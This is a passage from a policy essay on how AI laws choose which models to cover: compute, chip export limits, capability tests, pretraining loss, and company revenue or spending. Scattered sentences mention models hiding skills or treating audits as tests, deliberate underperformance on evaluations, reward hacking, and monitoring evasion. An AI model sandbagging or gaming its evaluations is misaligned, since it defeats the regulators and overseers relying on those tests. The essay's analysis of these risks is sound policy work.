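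If the legislature instead wants to watch the most advanced models of the day, a fixed threshold soon covers far too many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Over three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise to about 10²⁸ to keep tracking those models, but fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ to keep tracking a fixed ability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right direction is not obvious. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, which favors raising the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend moving it to 10²⁶. But the Act also covers risks from biological and chemical weapons, which favors lowering it.

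Lowering a threshold to keep covering a fixed level of ability also brings in many less capable models. If the compute needed for that ability fell tenfold each year, the threshold would have to drop from 10²⁶ to 10²³ in three years. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³, and most were far less capable than the best models even then, because their developers had used older methods. The legislature would have to cover hundreds of harmless models to catch a few efficient ones. A single threshold can therefore be both overinclusive and underinclusive, and adjusting the number can't fix both problems.

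### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considers the link between compute and risk very uncertain and quick to change, and argues that people are too confident about predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, argues that more compute doesn't reliably make a model more capable, because data and later training also matter. It also argues that a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous, because the danger depends on its safeguards and where people use it.

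Cohere mentions that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. This is a good argument against a parameter threshold but a weaker one against a compute threshold. Llama's developers trained it on much more text per parameter, so the gap in training compute was only about fivefold, roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama still performed better with less compute, and both models were below every general threshold in force today.

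Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They think compute should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which precautions a developer must take. They would let compute alone trigger some precautions, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also defend compute as an initial trigger and, as *Beyond Training* reports, accept that evaluations and monitoring after release must accompany it.

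The complaint that thresholds cover harmless models is weak if crossing the line leads only to a form or a test, because a false alarm then does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same argument about a duty to register large models with the government, where the worst result of a badly fitting threshold is that a few companies do more paperwork than intended. A threshold that could stop a company from releasing a model would require much more careful analysis.

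The reply is much weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, as the calculation for the 100 models showed. Most causes of drift produce misses, because better algorithms, distillation, longer answers and specialised training all make models below the line more capable. Heim and Koessler recognise this and expect it to happen gradually. But at threefold a year, a threshold is out by a factor of ten in about two years, and passing or amending a law can easily take that long.

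A better defense is that thresholds give officials early warning. A new ability will usually appear first in one of the largest models, which is above the line, so officials learn about it before smaller models catch up. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP has a dangerous new skill. To reproduce that skill with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, developers need a fiftyfold gain in efficiency, which takes about 3.6 years if efficiency triples each year or 1.7 years if it grows tenfold each year. In that time a government could lower the threshold or prepare for the danger in other ways.

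The warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and it won't always come. GPT-5 shows that new abilities don't always appear first in the model trained with the most compute, and a protein-design model can be better than every chatbot at designing proteins. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, also accepts that they could no longer usefully restrict compute if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks that a government relying on a compute limit for more than a few months would also have to restrict research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than limiting compute.

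Not all the laws contain the second stage that the defense relies on, either. Under SB 53, no test result releases a developer from its duties. In the EU the threshold is only a presumption, but Caputo expects it to matter more than that term implies. The Commission has limited staff and needs a way to choose which models to examine, so a model below the line may never get the individual attention that the Act allows.

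### Chips built to the limit

A company can respond to a threshold by changing its product just enough to fall below it. Many AI developers keep their training compute secret, so it is hard to tell whether they do this. Chip makers publish what their chips can do, so their response to American export controls is much easier to follow. These controls, which began in 2022, brought back the kind of performance limit that the United States used for computers in the 1990s.

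The first version required a license to sell China any chip that reached both of two limits. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for the chip's links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers) and links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

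Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and sold it as the H800. The H800's score was more than three times the limit, but a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so the slower links exempted it. Link speed was reasonable to measure because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. But engineers could work around slow links by arranging the calculation so that the chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

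| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the link speed test. A chip now needed a license if its score, renamed total processing performance, was at least 4,800, which covered the A800 and H800. Because the department expected companies to divide one powerful chip into several weaker ones, it also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. Sellers had to notify the government before selling chips in a band below these limits. The band started at a score of 2,400 for chips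 of fairly low density, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under 3.2.

Nvidia responded to both limits with a chip that fell just below the line, but the second limit achieved much more than the first. The H800 lost some link speed and kept all the computing performance, while the H20 lost about 85% of the H100's performance, which is what the government wanted. A product just below a limit shows that the limit failed only if the product still does what the limit was supposed to prevent.

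The H20, a chip designed to satisfy the government's limit, turned out to be more useful than the government expected. The limit measured arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Soon after the H20 went on sale, reasoning models became important. These models get more of their ability from writing very long answers, and the H20 is well suited to running them.

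In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 after all, and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. That summer it agreed to issue licenses in return for 15% of the revenue. It also abandoned a broader scheme from January 2025, described by Caputo, which would have divided the world into three tiers and limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year. A January 2026 rule kept the license requirement but let officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip's score is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, falls within those limits. Memory speed is now part of the test, but the higher limits reflect a change in policy more than a better measurement.

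A limit on individual chips also does not cover how many chips a buyer collects or what the buyer does with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the controls depend on officials being able to check who ends up with a chip and to stop buyers from combining weaker chips or renting stronger ones through the cloud, but give them no way to do either.

### Forty-nine employees

Many French labor laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied how French companies responded between 1995 and 2007. Normally there are slightly fewer companies at each larger size, but France had more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the laws cost companies about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor, and that some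 productive companies stayed small to avoid them.

Some of the other companies may only have reported that they were small. Later research by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues found that the bulge at 49 employees was much less pronounced in payroll records than in self-reported headcounts. So a threshold can change what companies do or only what they report, and the reported figures look the same either way.

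AI developers could respond in both ways. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that they might build smaller models, make a model do badly in tests on purpose, or spread training over so many devices that its compute becomes difficult to measure, giving them an excuse for not knowing they had crossed the line. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold adds to the incentives to find ways of using less compute. It surely does, but the added incentive is probably small for now, because compute is so expensive that developers would look for savings without any law. A model that stays under 10²⁵ FLOP because its developer was short of money also looks exactly like one kept under it to avoid the AI Act.

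Bunching would also be hard to detect. Where a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A dozen models all trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, could appear to be scattered between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. To detect bunching, officials would need compute figures from developers below the threshold, who have no duty to notify the Commission that they stayed there.

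## Capability tests and pretraining loss as closer proxies

Lawmakers who distrust compute as a proxy can set a capability threshold instead and test the finished model. A developer then can't avoid the rules by training more efficiently or by distilling someone else's model. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls between compute and capability tests as a proxy. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether companies should base limits on it.

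### From a test to a legal line

To use a capability test as a trigger, a legislature or its regulator has to choose the tasks, set the test conditions, score the model and decide which score brings the model under the law. Developers can dispute each of these steps.

Definitions based on capability can describe an ability in general words or set specific criteria for measuring it. *Legal Considerations* suggests that general words are more typical of a statute, while specific criteria may suit regulations better because agencies can update them more easily. President Biden's executive order used general words. It included the example of a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons, but set no test for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that would be much more specific. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps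 in a biological attack, with and without a model, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

Developers can prepare their models for tasks the regulator publishes, but if the tasks are secret, they can't check in advance whether the law will cover them. Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A law written in 2020 to cover models scoring above 95% would have applied to no one.

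Test conditions can affect a score as much as the tasks do. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the 100% result. A law that covered models scoring above 80% would apply to Astra only under the adapted setup, so the law has to specify the setup as well as the score. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, defines an "evaluation" as the whole measurement process, including the test conditions.

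A standard setup makes models easier to compare, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt their tools to it, and a law about danger should probably allow for that. The definition in President Biden's order covered models that "could be easily modified" to do dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. Evaluators would have to switch off the safeguards, try different tools and perhaps fine-tune the model. They could keep improving the setup indefinitely, so the law would also need to say how much effort is enough, for example 500 hours of expert work.

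Test results are also statistically uncertain. Suppose a law covers any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 5 percentage points. In a test, 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model, and 15 of another 50 succeed with it. The increase is 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27. Because the true increase could be above or below 5 points, the law covers the model if the developer bears the burden of proof, but not if the regulator does. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 570 novices in each group.

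A legal threshold also changes what developers want from a test. They normally want high scores to impress customers, so they have good reason to find the best setup. A developer close to a legal threshold would rather not try that setup. The model may also hide its skills. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. These audits examined how the model behaves, not how much it can do, so they don't show that it hides its skills, but a regulator would have to rule that out before relying on a low score. A high score is better evidence, provided the model didn't memorise the answers.

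Developers can test the finished model only after training. By then it is already on their computers, where employees can use it and thieves can try to steal it. Developers can test unfinished versions earlier, but an ability may appear only in the last stage of training. A duty to secure a model during training therefore needs a different trigger, or a prediction, like the clause in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 about performance that developers could reasonably expect.

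### Why strong models are harder to test

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability in units that legislators could understand. A model with a "time horizon" of five hours can complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human engineer five hours. A law could, for instance, cover every model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

That law would have been hard to apply even in early 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 24-hour threshold falls well inside that range. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests include few very long tasks, that many of the human completion times are guesses, and that the best models had solved nearly all the test tasks.

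The human times introduce their own error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's method therefore seems much better at measuring how fast AI is improving than at determining whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

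By June 2026 METR was running short of hard tasks. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) says that it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on other evidence, some of it from Anthropic. Without an upper limit, a regulator cannot conclude that a model is below a capability threshold.

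In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

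Tasks like these need human judges, who are slow and may disagree. One reason for using a number was to avoid these problems. But tests that a computer can mark tend to show models at their strongest, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in method may explain some of the gap.

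A doubled score also doesn't mean doubled ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every current measure of AI ability has this problem. A legislature that sets its threshold at half the level it considers dangerous therefore can't tell how large its safety margin is.

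### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss avoids most of this trouble because it needs no tasks, human volunteers or judges. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model some text that it hasn't seen and, at each point, looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

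**loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n***

If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three logarithms (with signs reversed) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.15 here. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

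Measuring a model's loss takes little compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it reads, so ten million tokens take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which an H100 chip running at half its top speed can do in a little over an hour. Researchers can also predict loss from a planned model's size and data more reliably than they can predict test scores, and they can watch it fall during training. A regulator could therefore learn that a model was approaching the loss threshold while the developer could still stop training.

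Loss also has a clear advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even if compute stays the same. It therefore captures much of the drift that makes compute thresholds outdated. Early evidence also suggested that loss tracks ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that pretrained models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, even when their sizes and amounts of training data differed. But these results cover models straight after pretraining, and reinforcement learning has since changed how much a model can gain afterwards.

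### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to agree on when to slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for making loss a shared measure to inform common safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he has also written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

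This proposal is for limits that companies would agree among themselves, rather than for a law. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. In legal terms, reaching that loss would trigger a duty to wait. Someone would also have to judge whether a company had reached the milestone, and progress in monitoring is much harder to measure than loss.

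The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own computer code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, puts the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of around 2, and thinks major advances in pretraining could follow as early as 2027.

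In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's 13 published models, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a company 2.7 years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

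Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that nobody knew beforehand what models would be able to do at a loss of 0.76 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The objection applies equally to the next range, because the companies could agree on 0.70 and measure it to three decimal places but would still be guessing what a model with that loss can do.

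### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

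Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them, make this point well. The last two columns below add a pair of invented limits, one at a loss of 0.89 and the other at a score of 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index | Past a loss limit of 0.89? | Past an index limit of 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
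| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI gave it further training in reasoning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. The two limits classify every model except GPT-4o differently. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

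Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training done after pretraining, except for the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed most of that progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly a loss limit would go out of date. It uses Epoch AI's public index of ability to compare 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval for the ratio: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it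 is, particularly because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan's third drawback is that shift of effort, and it is the most worrying for anyone considering making the proposal law. A company that has reached the loss limit can still scale up reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its score in a way the designers didn't want, as with the boat in CoastRunners. A badly placed compute threshold usually leaves a danger uncovered, but a limit on loss alone might also make that danger worse. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which might lead to a sudden jump once the limit lifts.

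The two sides are closer than this suggests. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements", so OpenAI wasn't asking companies to rely on loss alone. Kaplan wants to track models' general ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, Kaplan concedes that Anthropic's evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

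### Whether outsiders could check the numbers

Each company measures loss on its own private code, so its figures can't be compared with another company's. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the curves are comparable. A single legal loss limit of 0.70 would therefore mean something different for each company.

Losses are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 760 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss, the average per token, is 0.76. If the other uses 800 longer tokens, its loss is 0.95. A company could therefore make its model look weaker, to stay clear of a limit, just by using longer tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not allow for a change of this kind between GPT-4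 and GPT-4o. A fairly simple remedy is to divide by the number of characters instead. Ivanov also adjusted for tokens, and used text published after all the models' training data ended, so none of them could have seen it.

OpenAI admits that its test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement, and that newer models may do better simply because their training includes more code. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the results for open models, which answers part of Ord's criticism.

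A regulator could solve the problem of comparison by collecting new text, keeping it secret and running every developer's model on it. Developers would have to hand over their models from the end of pretraining, or at least let officials query them. Someone would also have to define when pretraining ends. A developer could leave code out of pretraining, teach it in the next stage and report a poor loss on code for a model that ends up programming very well. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be as capable as any other.

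Anthropic's ability index is even harder for outsiders to check. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group of that name, describes how Anthropic adapted Epoch's public index. Epoch's index combines many tests by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The index makes Kaplan's criticism of loss persuasive, but no regulator could enforce a limit of 140 on it without access to those tests.

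Outside evaluators could help, and Kaplan supports them, whereas The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in OpenAI's essays. But giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public can see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined something Kaplan wants to track, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that material had been redacted. A law could require companies to show the redacted evidence to officials in confidence, which a voluntary agreement can't do.

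### How close a score gets to the risk

A capability threshold still relies on proxies, because a test score stands in for what people could do with the model in practice, and that ability stands in for risk. If two models get the same score on a test of laboratory knowledge, but one developer offers its model through a filtered service and the other lets anyone download it, the risks are very different, yet the threshold applies to both equally. A test score is still a closer proxy for risk than compute is. A capability threshold doesn't exempt a model just because it was trained with fewer operations, or classify a large translation system as dangerous just because of its size.

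Pretraining loss is a closer proxy than compute, but not as close as capability tests. It would be a reasonable addition to compute as an early filter because it reflects better pretraining methods, but it would have missed o1 and o3. It is also almost useless for judging a specialist model such as ESM3, because how well a model predicts computer code has no bearing on how well it designs proteins.

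Closer proxies cost more to measure, and capability tests are more reliable when a model passes than when it fails. A model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better setup. A law could therefore apply its duties to any model that scores high on a recognised test, without exempting a model that another trigger already covers because of a low score alone. The law would then depend less on having a perfect test, but it would still need the other trigger.

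## Company revenue and spending as triggers

Lawmakers can avoid measuring models by regulating the companies that build them. An accountant can tell whether a developer had more than $500 million in revenue last year without knowing anything about training compute or test scores. Supporters of this approach, called entity-based regulation, think it also addresses the danger better, because much of the danger depends on how a company runs its whole operation.

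### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies developing it. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. They object only to proxies based on a model's properties. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took too little compute to come under California's SB 1047. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the group as a whole.

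Some risks come from a company's conduct rather than a model's properties. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Other risks come from combinations of models. A developer might own a powerful agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

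Covering the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to say how big a change makes a model new. A law that covers the company can instead require regular reports on any dangerous abilities the company has found in its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a trigger based directly on dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. They advise caution for now, because experts still disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them, and one purpose of the law is to find out. Unlike a spending trigger, this one would also give developers a good reason not to look for such properties, because a developer would come under the law only after finding one in its model.

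They expect rules on how people use AI to cover far too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking and other services. On a literal reading, the bill might have required a company to have a plan just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedents are finance and insurance, where many American rules depend on a company's size or type. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank continuously. By contrast, a drug takes years to develop, and nothing the manufacturer does after shipping it will usually make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing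 their systems and users keep finding new ways to attack them.

One sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker's spending on lane-keeping software wouldn't count. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

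### The revenue tests in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a developer that meets the compute threshold has more duties if its revenue is also above $500 million. The text reproduced by AGORA calls such a company a "large frontier developer" and counts the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Suppose a company puts its researchers in one subsidiary, which earns nothing, and its sales staff in another, which earns $3 billion. The law adds their revenues together, so the researchers' subsidiary still counts as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to similar tests in banking and labor law in answering the objection that developers could escape a spending trigger by splitting themselves up. They also expect such tricks to be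 obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Crossing the revenue line changes a developer's duties considerably:

| Every frontier developer in California | Large frontier developers must also |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Summarise their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' part in them |
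| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Send the state regular summaries of risks from using their models internally |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company |

The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that provision. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.

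New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

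The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even in California, the question of which companies to cover is still open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

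### Revenue compared with research spending

Company size is an attractive trigger mainly because the alternatives are awkward to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. A developer can't apply that definition without knowing how well its rivals' models perform, and its status could change when a rival releases something new. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges in its appendix on thresholds that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

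Revenue is the easiest of these to audit, since large companies have accountants who calculate it under established rules. People can still disagree about what to count. Suppose a cloud company sells $600 million of access to a developer's model and keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $600 million if its accounts include the whole price, but $480 million if they include only its share. Companies might also hold their revenue down, as French firms held down their headcounts, but few would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

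Spending on AI research is more closely connected with risk than revenue is, because it reflects what the company is trying to build, but it is harder to define. If a developer buys $4 billion worth of chips and its accountants spread the cost over five years, its recorded spending is $800 million a year, below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. If the law instead counts the payment when the company makes it, the developer spends $4 billion that year. If the developer uses half the chips to serve customers, someone also has to decide how much of the cost was research.

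The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses the first problem by counting AI development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. The bill also uses both revenue and spending as triggers. A developer of a frontier model is "large" only if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A licensed outside body must also assess "very large" developers, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

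The bill counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the spending threshold has a slight reason to delay safety work. Counting spending over 36 months instead of one year is sensible, because a single year of low spending won't exempt a company.

| Law or proposal | Size test | Must the company also have trained a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion of AI research spending last year, or planned this year | No |
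| RAISE Act as first passed | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Yes |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Yes |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. That is plausible if the law is meant to monitor the leading companies. But a spending threshold meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because the price of computing falls while better methods reduce the amount needed. If the compute needed for the ability fell to a third each year and the price of each operation halved every two years, training that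 cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $13 million in 2029.

The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to correct thresholds that are set too high. It directs officials to aim the thresholds at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but only lets them raise the thresholds. If a cheaply developed model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover its developer.

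Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to this problem. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules.

### The California Report's doubts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, divides thresholds into four kinds:

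- **Developer-level** thresholds measure the company, for example by its number of employees. American workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer from keeping injury records.
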